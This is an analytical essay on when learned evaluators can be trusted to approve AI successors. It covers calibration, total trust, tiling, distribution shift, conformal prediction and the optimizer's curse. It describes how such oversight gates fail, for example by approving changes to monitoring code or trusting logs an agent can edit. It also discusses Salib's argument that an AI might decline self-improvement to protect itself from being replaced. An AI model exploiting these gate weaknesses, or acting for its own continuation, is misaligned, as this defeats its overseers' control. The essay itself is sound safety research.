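The third premise depends heavily on the word "predictably". A good estimator makes no errors that are predictable from its own information. A proposer that has more information about the candidate, or has tested thousands of variants against the evaluator, may well be able to predict some of the evaluator's errors. If the gate picks the highest scorer out of many candidates, that score will tend to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased.

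The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks Löb's theorem rules out sensible self-improvement. But it doesn't show that any particular trained predictor satisfies the premises.

### How many changes, and is there an adversary?

Christiano also disputes that approvals need extreme confidence. He thinks the relevant number of modifications is more like tens, whereas some researchers imagine billions, any of which could ruin the AI. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14. By then, he argues, the AI is so much better at designing AI that earlier work on the problem is obsolete.

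Waiting until small changes add up to a 30% speedup doesn't slow a team much either. While it waits, the team could have been working up to 1.3 times as fast, so it loses at most 1 − 1/1.3, or 23%, of the work it could have done. This fits Christiano's figure of less than 25%. If the gains would have come in smoothly and each had sped up the rest of the work, the loss is about 13%.

This is a good argument for approving successors in a few large, carefully checked steps. But "tens" is the number of changes the gate accepts. A search may go through thousands of candidates to find them, and every bad candidate is another chance for a false approval. And although a fourteenfold improvement may make old engineering work obsolete, a mistake in an early successor's goals can pass to all the later ones.

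Christiano's claim that AI design generally has no adversary seems relatively weak. He argues that bugs are most dangerous in computer security because attackers search for improbable cases, and that an ordinary bug rarely makes a program work almost as intended but pursue a different goal. He thinks the closest thing to an attacker is the AI's own drive to maximize its goals, but he doesn't consider the two relevantly similar.

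But a search can act like an attacker without any hostile intent. The genetic algorithm in Bird and Layzell's experiment produced a makeshift radio instead of an oscillator because it kept whatever passed the test. The claim that the evaluator faces no attacker is plausible when engineers write a change for their own reasons and then submit it for approval, but much less plausible when a proposer generates candidates in order to get them approved.

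Christiano also relies on continued supervision. Earlier versions can watch their successors work, several supervisory systems are unlikely to fail in the same situation, and a successor that is only slightly better is particularly easy for the old system to check. These precautions are sensible, but an evaluator that gives a single score before deployment provides none of them, so designers would have to add them.

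### Why calibration is not enough

A learned evaluator's track record can help justify trusting its scores. An evaluator is *calibrated* if each prediction matches the average outcome among the cases given that prediction. For example, if it gives many candidates a 90% chance of being an improvement, about 90% of them should be improvements.

A calibrated evaluator can still be the wrong one to trust with a decision. In an invented example, an evaluator gives each of 100 candidates a 90% chance of being an improvement. An improvement gains 1 point and a failure loses 5, so by its estimates each approval brings an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points.

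| Kind of candidate | Number | Predicted chance of improvement | Actual improvements | Predicted points if all are approved | Actual points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 80 | 90% | 78 | +32 | +68 |
| Patch to the monitoring code | 20 | 90% | 12 | +8 | −28 |
| All candidates | 100 | 90% | 90 | +40 | +40 |

The evaluator is perfectly calibrated overall, and its predicted total is exactly right, because two errors cancel out. It underrates ordinary patches and overrates changes to the monitoring code. Designers who know this should let it decide on ordinary patches but reject every change to the monitoring code, which raises the total from 40 points to 68.

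Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, use a more demanding condition called *total trust*, which comes from work by Dorst and colleagues (2021). A principal, the person deciding whether to delegate, totally trusts an agent if

*E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t*

Here E(X) is the agent's expectation of X and E_π is the principal's. If all the principal learns is that the agent's estimate of X has reached some threshold, her own estimate must reach that threshold too. In the example, let X be the points from approving a candidate that changes the monitoring code, and 0 for any other candidate. When the evaluator expects 0.4, designers who know its record expect −28/20 = −1.4, so they do not totally trust it.

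The condition has to be this broad because of a theorem from the same earlier work. If the principal and the agent want the same things, the principal totally trusts the agent exactly when she would let it make any decision for her, whatever the options.

But total trust does not require perfect calibration. In an example by Herrmann and colleagues, the world is in state a or state b, and the principal gives each 50%. The agent assigns 80% to a when the state is a, and 90% to b when the state is b. It is underconfident, because the state it favors is always the true one. The principal can still trust it totally. If naming the right state wins 1 and naming the wrong one loses 1, she expects 0 from naming the state herself and 1 from delegating.

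### Delegating to an agent with different goals

A successor may also want different things from the agent or person approving it. Herrmann and colleagues prove that an approver will be willing to delegate every possible decision to a successor only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. If the approver would strictly prefer one action to another after learning the successor's beliefs and goals, the successor must strictly prefer it too. The proof assumes that the successor is certain of its own beliefs and goals and that the set of possible actions is rich enough.

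Far less agreement is enough for a limited set of decisions. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. The agent will forecast either a 60% or a 40% chance, and she is sure it will rain in the first case and stay dry in the second. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the agent will refuse it even after forecasting 60%, though she would buy it if she heard that forecast. She should still delegate the purchase, because she does not expect to do better at any price by deciding without the forecast.

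Approving a successor also changes which decisions come up, which the paper calls the agent's *reach*. A more capable system has options that the principal lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may face situations she never would, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. She therefore has to compare how well she would do on her own problems with how well the agent would do on its problems.

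Suppose the current agent earns 2 points on each problem it can handle. A successor can handle new problems worth 4 points each but wastes a quarter of that value on its own goals. It still delivers 3 points, so approving it makes sense. But if one in every hundred of those new problems ends in a loss of 200 points, the successor's average falls to about 1, which is less than the current agent earns, and approving it no longer makes sense.

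This is more useful to an evaluator than a demand for perfect alignment, because it specifies what to estimate. The estimate is hard to make, though, because records of earlier successors provide little evidence about problems that only the new one can reach, and rare disasters may matter more than everything in the records. The framework also assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks.

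### Trusting one's own later judgement

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone knows whether they are true. The probabilities work like market prices, and no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

One of its theorems describes a kind of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on later giving a statement a probability above p, a logical inductor already gives that statement a probability of at least p. This closely resembles total trust, with the later inductor as the adviser. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is approximate and probabilistic.

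The guarantee holds only in the limit, as the logical inductor keeps reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. So the theorem can't be used to certify any particular approval. It also concerns a later self that still reasons by the same method, but a successor may reason quite differently.

Demski and colleagues study when an agent would leave its later self unmodified. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance, and that a set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties have no motive to change them over time. Some earlier tiling results used logic and were limited by Löb's theorem. Others used reflective oracles, imaginary devices that can look up the output of any computation, including the agent's own. An agent that can foresee everything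 its successor will do can easily trust it, but no such device seems possible in our universe. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work with him on tiling, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough.

The theorem is about *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay expects to gain ($100 − $10)/2 = $45. An ordinary agent refuses to pay once it sees heads, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent has no such reason because it would pay without being rewritten.

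The version in the theorem, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation separately. Under the following five assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Making a modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and responding that way anyway |
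| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects a choice made by maximizing to turn out at least as well as the best choice it could name now |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation is still best when it chooses two responses together |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, but need not know which action the rule will pick |

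The proof considers a modification that would fix some future response in advance. Fairness implies that this is worth no more than the best possible pair of present action and future response. Under the faith assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the future response to a maximizing choice. The last two assumptions imply that the agent will make such a choice anyway, so it gains nothing from the modification.

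Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on self-modification are severe. They compare the faith assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and say it almost violates the principle that an agent cannot foresee a smarter successor's choices.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, relaxes this assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choice is off by at most ε, no modification looks more than ε better than making no change. Under further conditions on how the agent learns, the average error shrinks to zero over many rounds. Occasional large errors can still continue, so this result gives little assurance if one false approval is irreversible.

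For a learned gate, the theorem's larger limitation is that it uses only the agent's own expectations. It describes an agent that is satisfied with its later decisions, but other people may have no reason to be. It also gives a reason to leave a good decision procedure unchanged, whereas a gate has to judge successors built to be different.

### Would an agent without such grounds refuse to improve itself?

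Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have strong reasons not to, because more capable successors would threaten them in the same way that more capable AI threatens people.

Giving the successor the same objective does not remove the threat. If a paper-clip maker gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, a successor built with a copy of that objective is a stronger competitor. The agent could avoid this by sharing a single objective function with its successor, or by retraining itself to become the successor. But training does not reliably produce the goal that the objective describes. Salib cites a system that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. Similarly, a system rewarded for paper clips may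 come to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. The successor makes more clips but fails at the old agent's real goal. The agent can't easily copy that goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

Whether an agent holds back depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving themselves and aligning the result. Salib expects AI systems to acquire them in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human level for a time, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

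Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds are weak counterexamples to Salib's argument, because people set up those searches and Salib explicitly excludes tools that have no model of their own goals. His argument is weaker where it infers that an agent would refuse to build a successor it can't perfectly align. Suppose an agent values its present prospects at 1. A successor has a 70% chance of sharing its goals. The agent values that outcome at 3 and the alternative at 0. The expected value is 2.1, so the agent should go ahead despite the 30% risk. Refusing may also be risky because, as Salib notes, people tend to stop running models once they have better ones.

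An agent also has to notice when it lacks good grounds for trusting the evaluator. In the example of the 100 candidates, an agent that relied on the evaluator would have seen a 90% chance of success for each change to its monitoring code and would have had no reason to hesitate.

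## Calibration when successors differ from the evaluator's training examples

The evaluator in that example gave each of 100 candidates a 90% chance of being an improvement, and 90 of them were improvements. Those candidates were 80 ordinary patches and 20 changes to the monitoring code. If the proposer now submits 20 ordinary patches and 80 monitoring changes, and each kind succeeds as often as before, only 67 or 68 of the 100 will be improvements, but the evaluator will still predict 90. Its predictions were calibrated for the original mix of candidates, and the proposer determines that mix.

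### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Let X be a candidate and s(X) the probability of improvement that the evaluator gives it. Let Y be 1 if the candidate turns out to be an improvement and 0 otherwise. The evaluator is calibrated if

*P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p, for every probability p that it gives*

P is defined over a population of candidates, so an evaluator can be calibrated for one population and not for another. A weaker condition than the equation is that the average prediction matches the overall success rate. A stronger condition is that the equation holds separately for each kind of candidate. The evaluator in the example fails this stronger condition. An evaluator that gave ordinary patches 97.5% and monitoring changes 60% would meet it, and would stay calibrated for any mix of the two. But its designers would need to know in advance which kinds matter and have past cases of each.

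Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates after predictions are sorted into bins, such as 80% to 90%. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a predictor which always gives the overall success rate has an error of zero, though it cannot tell any two candidates apart. The table compares three invented evaluators on the same 100 candidates, half of which are improvements.

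| Evaluator's predictions | Calibration error | Accuracy (accepting 50% or higher) | Ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every candidate | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 99% for every improvement, 98% for the rest | 0.485 | 50% | 100% | 0.48 |
| 90% for a group with 45 improvements in 50, 10% for a group with 5 in 50 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The ranking score is the chance that a random improvement scores higher than a random non-improvement, with ties counted as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. Agnihotri and Kapoor rely on the Brier score more than on calibration error because it penalizes uninformative probabilities as well as wrong ones.

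A predictor can pick the best of several candidates if it ranks them accurately. To decide whether the best one is good enough to replace the current agent, it also needs to be calibrated, because that decision requires weighing the chance of success against the harm from failure.

### The same gate with different proposals

Take a gate that accepts 80% of good candidates and 5% of harmful ones. How many of its approvals are harmful depends on what it is shown:

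| Harmful share of proposals | Harmful share of approvals |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 36% |

The gate approves 80% of good proposals and 5% of harmful ones, so it always improves the odds that a proposal is good by a factor of 0.80/0.05 = 16. Engineers who tested it with a careful proposer, whose candidates were harmful about 1% of the time, would have seen about one harmful approval in 1,600. If half the candidates are harmful, the same gate approves one harmful candidate for every 16 good ones, so one approval in 17 is harmful.

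Statisticians call it *label shift* when the proportions of good and harmful candidates change but each kind looks the same as before. Designers who know the new proportions can recalculate the risk, but they rarely know them, because a harmful candidate that the predictor approves may go unnoticed for a long time. The 80% and 5% rates may also change when the candidates themselves do.

### How successors differ from their predecessors

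Under *covariate shift*, candidates have new features or a new mix of old ones, but a candidate with given features still turns out as it would have before. The 80 monitoring changes are an example. A successor built on a newer model may be even further from the evaluator's training data, because it may write longer patches or use tools no earlier agent had.

The relation between features and outcomes can also change. A clean activity log is good evidence about an agent, but only weak evidence if the agent can edit its logs. In one real case, the Self-Taught Optimizer's rewritten code helped with GPT-4, but the same code did not help with GPT-3.5.

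A shift can also come from the design process. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this *feedback covariate shift*. In its example, an engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the measurements and uses it to propose a brighter protein. The new protein therefore depends on the training data, including its errors. If a few measurements were too high by chance and made the model overrate some pattern, the engineer will tend to get proteins with that pattern. When a proposer uses the evaluator's scores to choose which successors to submit, those successors depend on the evaluator's training data in the same way.

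A protein engineer can make a candidate protein and measure it, but nobody has yet observed how agents much more capable than today's turn out over years of use. The evaluator therefore has no labels for the candidates on which its mistakes would matter most.

Ordinary validation hides the problem because engineers usually split their data at random into training and test cases, which makes the two sets resemble each other. *Robust Validation* (2020) reports experiments on nine datasets in which the test cases were shifted along the direction where the data varied most. Even with small shifts, prediction intervals from a standard method often contained the true value much less frequently than they should have. A more realistic check for an evaluator of successors is to train it on the earlier generations and test it on the latest one.

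### How learned judges cope with stronger models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on language models that judge other models' answers, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used competition-style maths problems with known answers and divided the answering models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. A judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. The researchers trained judges from three base models with three training methods, and every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers.

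Outdated training data caused part of that drop, since training judges on the strong models' answers consistently made them better at judging those answers. The drop alone doesn't show this, because strong models' mistakes could also be harder to spot. The newer judges still did well on the weak models' answers. Training on a new model's answers works in maths because an answer key can be used to label them immediately.

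For a gate, it matters which errors the judge makes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 models that generated answers. The judges accepted most correct answers whichever model wrote them, but they caught a much smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Nearly all judges showed this pattern in all three subject areas. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models carried an early mistake through a consistent, well-organized solution.

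*Hard2Verify* (2025) found something similar for individual steps in difficult maths solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. A gate that wrongly rejected correct work in this way would miss improvements.

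A lower detection rate does not always mean more false approvals, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose half of a weak proposer's candidates are bad and the gate accepts 5% of those. Only 10% of a stronger proposer's candidates are bad, but the gate accepts 20% of those. If the gate accepts 80% of good candidates in both cases, the bad share of approvals falls from 5.9% to 2.7%. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but less so about successors with the wrong goals, since there is no similar reason to expect greater capability to make those rarer.

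Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's calibration while the model it judged was being trained. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model, built by the company they work for, that estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct. They fitted its calibration to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze it. They used its estimates as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose score on a maths benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. On 25,600 answers produced during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a judge that was built on the same base model but used ordinary next-word probabilities.

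So a frozen calibration can stay accurate after some change in the model it judges. But the judge here was about 15 times the size of that model, and a predictor that approves successors may have to judge a model more capable than itself. The calibration also failed on harder problems. On those that the small model mostly got wrong, the judge's average estimate of success was 28%, while the actual rate was 17%.

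The judge that scores best on existing data will not necessarily judge unfamiliar successors well. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge saved after 250 training steps trained other models better than a later version that was more accurate on familiar answers. The cause is uncertain because the final scores came from another learned model, whose scoring may also have shifted.

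### Reweighting past cases

If only the mix of candidates has changed, designers can correct for it by *importance weighting*. They give each past case with features x the weight

*w(x) = (how common x is among new candidates) / (how common x was among past ones)*

Suppose an evaluator has judged 900 small patches, with a 5% error rate, and 100 complete redesigns, with a 30% error rate. Its overall error rate is 7.5%. If half of the new candidates are redesigns, each old redesign gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each old patch a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. With these weights, the error rate for the new mix is 17.5%.

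The correction becomes unreliable as redesigns get rarer in the record, because a few cases then have to stand in for half of the new candidates. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is (Σw)²/Σw², the *effective sample size*:

| Redesigns among 1,000 past cases | Weight of each redesign | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
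| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

If the record contains only one redesign, the estimated error rate is 2.5% if the evaluator judged it correctly and 52.5% if it did not. If the record contains no redesigns, it provides no information about them, and the formula divides by zero. Real candidates differ in many more ways, so a successor can easily have a combination of features that no earlier candidate had.

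*Off-policy correction* applies the same idea to reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human judgement in language model training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model at intervals, with extra weight on old answers that the language model has become more likely to give. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probability that the original language model would give each answer. The past successors on record may have come from several proposers, some of them human, for whom nobody has such probabilities.

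Formal guarantees for self-improvement often assume that there is no distribution shift. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that an agent that modifies itself can still learn under certain conditions, but they assume that all data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They warn that if the agent selects data by looking at labels or validation results, the guarantees may fail without a correction such as importance weighting.

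### Prediction intervals with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the scores of any predictor into intervals with a known success rate. Take a frozen evaluator and 99 past candidates that its designers did not use for training:

1. Record the evaluator's error on each of the 99.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, q.
3. For a new candidate with predicted score m, report the interval from m − q to m + q.

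If the new candidate is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being q or less, in which case the interval contains the true score. This holds even for a very inaccurate evaluator, though its intervals will be very wide.

A 95% coverage guarantee is an average over all candidates, so it may not hold for the ones a gate approves. Suppose a cautious gate accepts a candidate only if the bottom of its prediction interval is above the current agent's score. If the gate approves one candidate in 20, every approval could be a mistake while 95% of all intervals still contain the true score.

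*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method by giving each past error an importance weight. The paper tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a target of 90%. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift but only 82.2% with one. Under the shift, the true weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights estimated by a classifier trained to tell new cases from old ones raised it to 91.0%. The classifier needs no outcomes for the new cases, which would help greatly with successors. However, each measurement had only five features, and the old and new cases overlapped.

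The theorem requires overlap, meaning that any candidate that can occur now must also have been possible before. *KMM-CP* (2026), a more recent method for the same problem, makes the same assumption.

Fannjiang and colleagues dealt with feedback from the design process. Their method adds the new protein to the data with an assumed brightness y, then leaves out each training protein in turn and retrains the model. It calculates the probability that the design procedure would have proposed the omitted protein and uses this to set that protein's weight. The interval contains every y for which the new protein's error is not unusually large. The method works for any prediction algorithm if the design procedure's probabilities are known and the overlap condition holds for every dataset that could have arisen.

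They tested it on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all of which other researchers had already measured. The model learned from 96, 192 or 384 of these, and the design procedure picked a protein at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). Every variant is therefore equally likely at λ = 0, while at λ = 6 one extra unit of predicted brightness makes a variant about 400 times as likely. For blue fluorescence, coverage met the 90% target and peaked at 92.4%, with 96 training proteins and λ = 6.

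With the strongest selection and 96 or 192 training proteins, however, many of those intervals were useless because they covered the whole range of brightness in the dataset. For red fluorescence, the researchers also checked how often the interval's lower end exceeded the brightness of one of the natural parent proteins, a test much like the cautious gate's. This happened less often above λ = 2, although the predicted brightness kept rising.

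A larger experiment used a neural network as the predictor and more than 8.5 million variants of a virus shell for gene therapy. Coverage was again very close to 90%. At λ = 7, the strongest selection, more than 17% of the designed proteins received an infinitely wide interval.

For this larger dataset, the researchers held back some cases to measure the errors, which made the calculation much simpler. Once the predictor is fixed, the held-back cases are independent of the new designs, so Tibshirani's method applies. A frozen evaluator allows the same simplification for a single round of proposals.

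Over several rounds, each new proposal can depend on all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that valid intervals exist for any pattern of dependence. The general method requires knowing the probability of every order in which the data could have arrived, and ten past cases plus one new one can arrive in about 40 million orders. If the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, most of the calculation cancels out. Prinster and colleagues also developed an approximation that uses only the most recent steps.

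With three or four steps, this approximation kept coverage at the target through ten rounds of protein design, while the coverage of single-round methods fell below it. With three steps, it also worked over 70 rounds in which a program chose the cases with the most uncertain predictions. In both experiments, the program received the true outcome after each round, but a gate for successors might have to approve several generations before receiving the outcome of the first.

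All these methods promise at least the chosen coverage on average. They differ in how the new candidates may arise and in what the designers must know:

| Method | How new candidates may arise | What designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | In the same way as the old ones | Nothing more |
| Tibshirani and colleagues | From a different mix that does not depend on the past cases | The weights, or enough new candidates to estimate them |
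| Fannjiang and colleagues | From one round of design based on the past cases | What the design procedure would have proposed from slightly different data |
| Prinster and colleagues (multi-step version) | From many rounds, each based on everything before | The proposal probabilities in every round |

None of the three extensions in the table allows for a change in the relation between features and outcomes. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers methods for label shift and results for shifts of limited size. To use the results for limited shifts, designers would need a limit on how differently a successor could behave from a predecessor with the same features, which they cannot get from past data.

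### Declining to judge

An infinite interval at least shows that the evaluator has no basis for a verdict. Weighted conformal prediction gives an infinite interval when the new candidate's share of the total weight is greater than the permitted error rate. In the example with 1,000 past cases, a 90% interval for a redesign is infinite if the record contains four redesigns or fewer. A finite 99% interval requires at least 50. When the interval is infinite, the gate can abstain and not treat the score as evidence for or against the candidate.

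The value of abstaining depends on whether a trial or an expert can then assess the redesign. Suppose a redesign has an 80% chance of being good, which would gain 10 points, and otherwise loses 50. Approving it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the gate should not approve it. If a safe trial loses 1 point but reveals whether the redesign is good, running the trial first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If no trial or expert is available, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting, and the agent misses an improvement in four out of five such cases.

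These losses fall mostly on unusual candidates, which may include the best ones. In the virus-shell experiment, stronger selection produced proteins that really were better on average, but also more infinite intervals. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a moderate λ of 4 or 5 as a compromise. Prinster and colleagues found that limiting how strongly the program favoured any one case could eliminate infinite intervals without losing coverage. For a self-improving agent, this would mean moving to new designs in smaller steps and collecting outcomes along the way.

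Signals other than an interval can also trigger abstention. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for changes in the distribution of scores, disagreement among judges, and high scores that independent tests do not support. These signals do not require density estimates, but they can miss an error that all the judges share.

Caution can also stop progress altogether. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. Under its rule, an agent adopts a change only if the measured gains on failed tasks exceed the largest loss the change might cause on tasks the agent already handles, plus a margin for measurement error. This limits the probability of adopting a change that does not really improve the agent, as long as the tasks still come from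 the same distribution. The designers have to refresh the reference data after each adoption.

The rule has a ceiling. Let J be the agent's average reward, Z its failure rate, δ the change it tolerates on tasks it already handles, and ε the measurement error. The rule can approve an improvement only if

*J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε*

When the reward is the success rate, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the rule cannot approve any candidate once the agent succeeds on about 93% of tasks, even if better versions exist. Cai and colleagues also give a rule that measures each candidate's own losses on old tasks instead of assuming the largest tolerated loss. This rule can approve improvements above the original ceiling, but confirming them can take more testing as the remaining gains shrink.

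## Why the highest-scoring proposal disappoints: evidence from reward models

Even an unbiased evaluator that nobody is trying to fool tends to overrate the highest scorer among many candidates. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and the winner has usually benefited from both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

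Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. With 1,000 candidates:

1. The variances add up to 2, so the evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.
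3. The true score and the error have identical distributions, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3.

| Candidates compared | Winner's score | Winner's true score | Best true score among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

In this example, searching more still finds better candidates, but the winner's score is always twice its expected true value. Suppose the winner scores 4.6 and replacing the current agent has drawbacks equivalent to losing 3 points. A gate that takes the score at face value will approve the winner, whose true value averages 2.3, for an average net loss of 0.7 points.

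*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the curse without assuming normal distributions. Let i be the candidate with the highest score and j the one with the highest true value. Candidate i scores at least as high as j, and its true value is at most as high, so the evaluator overestimates i by at least as much as it overestimates j. Its average error on j is zero, because the true values alone determine which candidate is j. Its average error on i is therefore zero or more.

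The overestimate is largest, relative to the size of the errors, when the candidates are equally good. It averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three equal candidates and 1.54 with ten. If the three true scores are one standard deviation apart, the evaluator picks the best candidate 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported an average overestimate of 0.22 for that case, but corrected this to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation.

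An evaluator can be unbiased without being calibrated. The evaluator in the example is unbiased because its scores are right on average for candidates of any given true value. But the candidates it scores at 4.6 are worth 2.3 on average, so a calibrated evaluator would have given the winner 2.3. To learn this correction from experience, designers need past candidates with very high scores, and a record of 1,000 contains only one or two that scored above 4.

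### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, a probability distribution for the true scores before the evaluator has judged anything. Let m be the mean of the true scores, τ their standard deviation and σ the standard deviation of the error. If both distributions are normal, a score of s becomes

*corrected score = m + (s − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)*

In the example, this correction halves every score. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why the correction removes disappointment on average. The corrected score is by definition the average true score given the evaluator's outputs, and the gate's choice depends only on those outputs.

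If the errors are equally large for all candidates, the correction leaves their order unchanged. It can change the winner when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose τ is 1 and m is 0. A small patch scores 2 with an error of 0.5, so its corrected score is 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6. A complete redesign scores 3 with an error of 2, so its corrected score is only 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, and the gate should choose the patch.

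The correction is only as accurate as the prior. In the next table, designers assume that true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and so halve the winner's score, but the actual standard deviation may differ.

| Actual standard deviation of true scores | Winner's score (best of 1,000) | Corrected score | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
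| 0 (all candidates equal) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

If the candidates differ less than the designers think, the correction is too weak. According to the 2019 post, this is the usual error, because people who know little about the true values tend to choose a wide prior. Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, another post that recommends the method, asked where the prior should come from, and one warned that it might just hide old mistakes. Designers of a gate can estimate the prior from earlier candidates, but a new proposer may produce candidates with a different spread.

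With a second evaluator, the gate can do without a prior. It picks the winner using the first evaluator's scores, then estimates the winner's value using only the second evaluator's score. If the second score is unbiased and its error is independent of the first evaluator's error, the average disappointment is zero. But two evaluators trained on the same labels will probably share errors. The protection also disappears if the proposer keeps submitting winners until one scores well on the second evaluator, because the gate is then selecting on the second score too.

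### When a few errors are enormous

The errors so far were normally distributed, so very large ones were extremely rare. A real evaluator might be roughly right about most candidates but very wrong about a few, for example because those few trigger a bug in the scoring code. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function.

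Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that errors in predicted scores can make selection useless. They consider a gate that accepts every candidate whose predicted score is above a threshold, with errors independent of the true scores. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true scores, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true score of accepted candidates back down to the average for all candidates. If the errors have very light tails, as normal errors do, and true scores have no upper limit, the average rises without limit as the threshold rises.

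The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both have a standard deviation of 1.73, and the true scores are standard normal.

| Candidate's score | Average true score, normal errors | Average true score, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |

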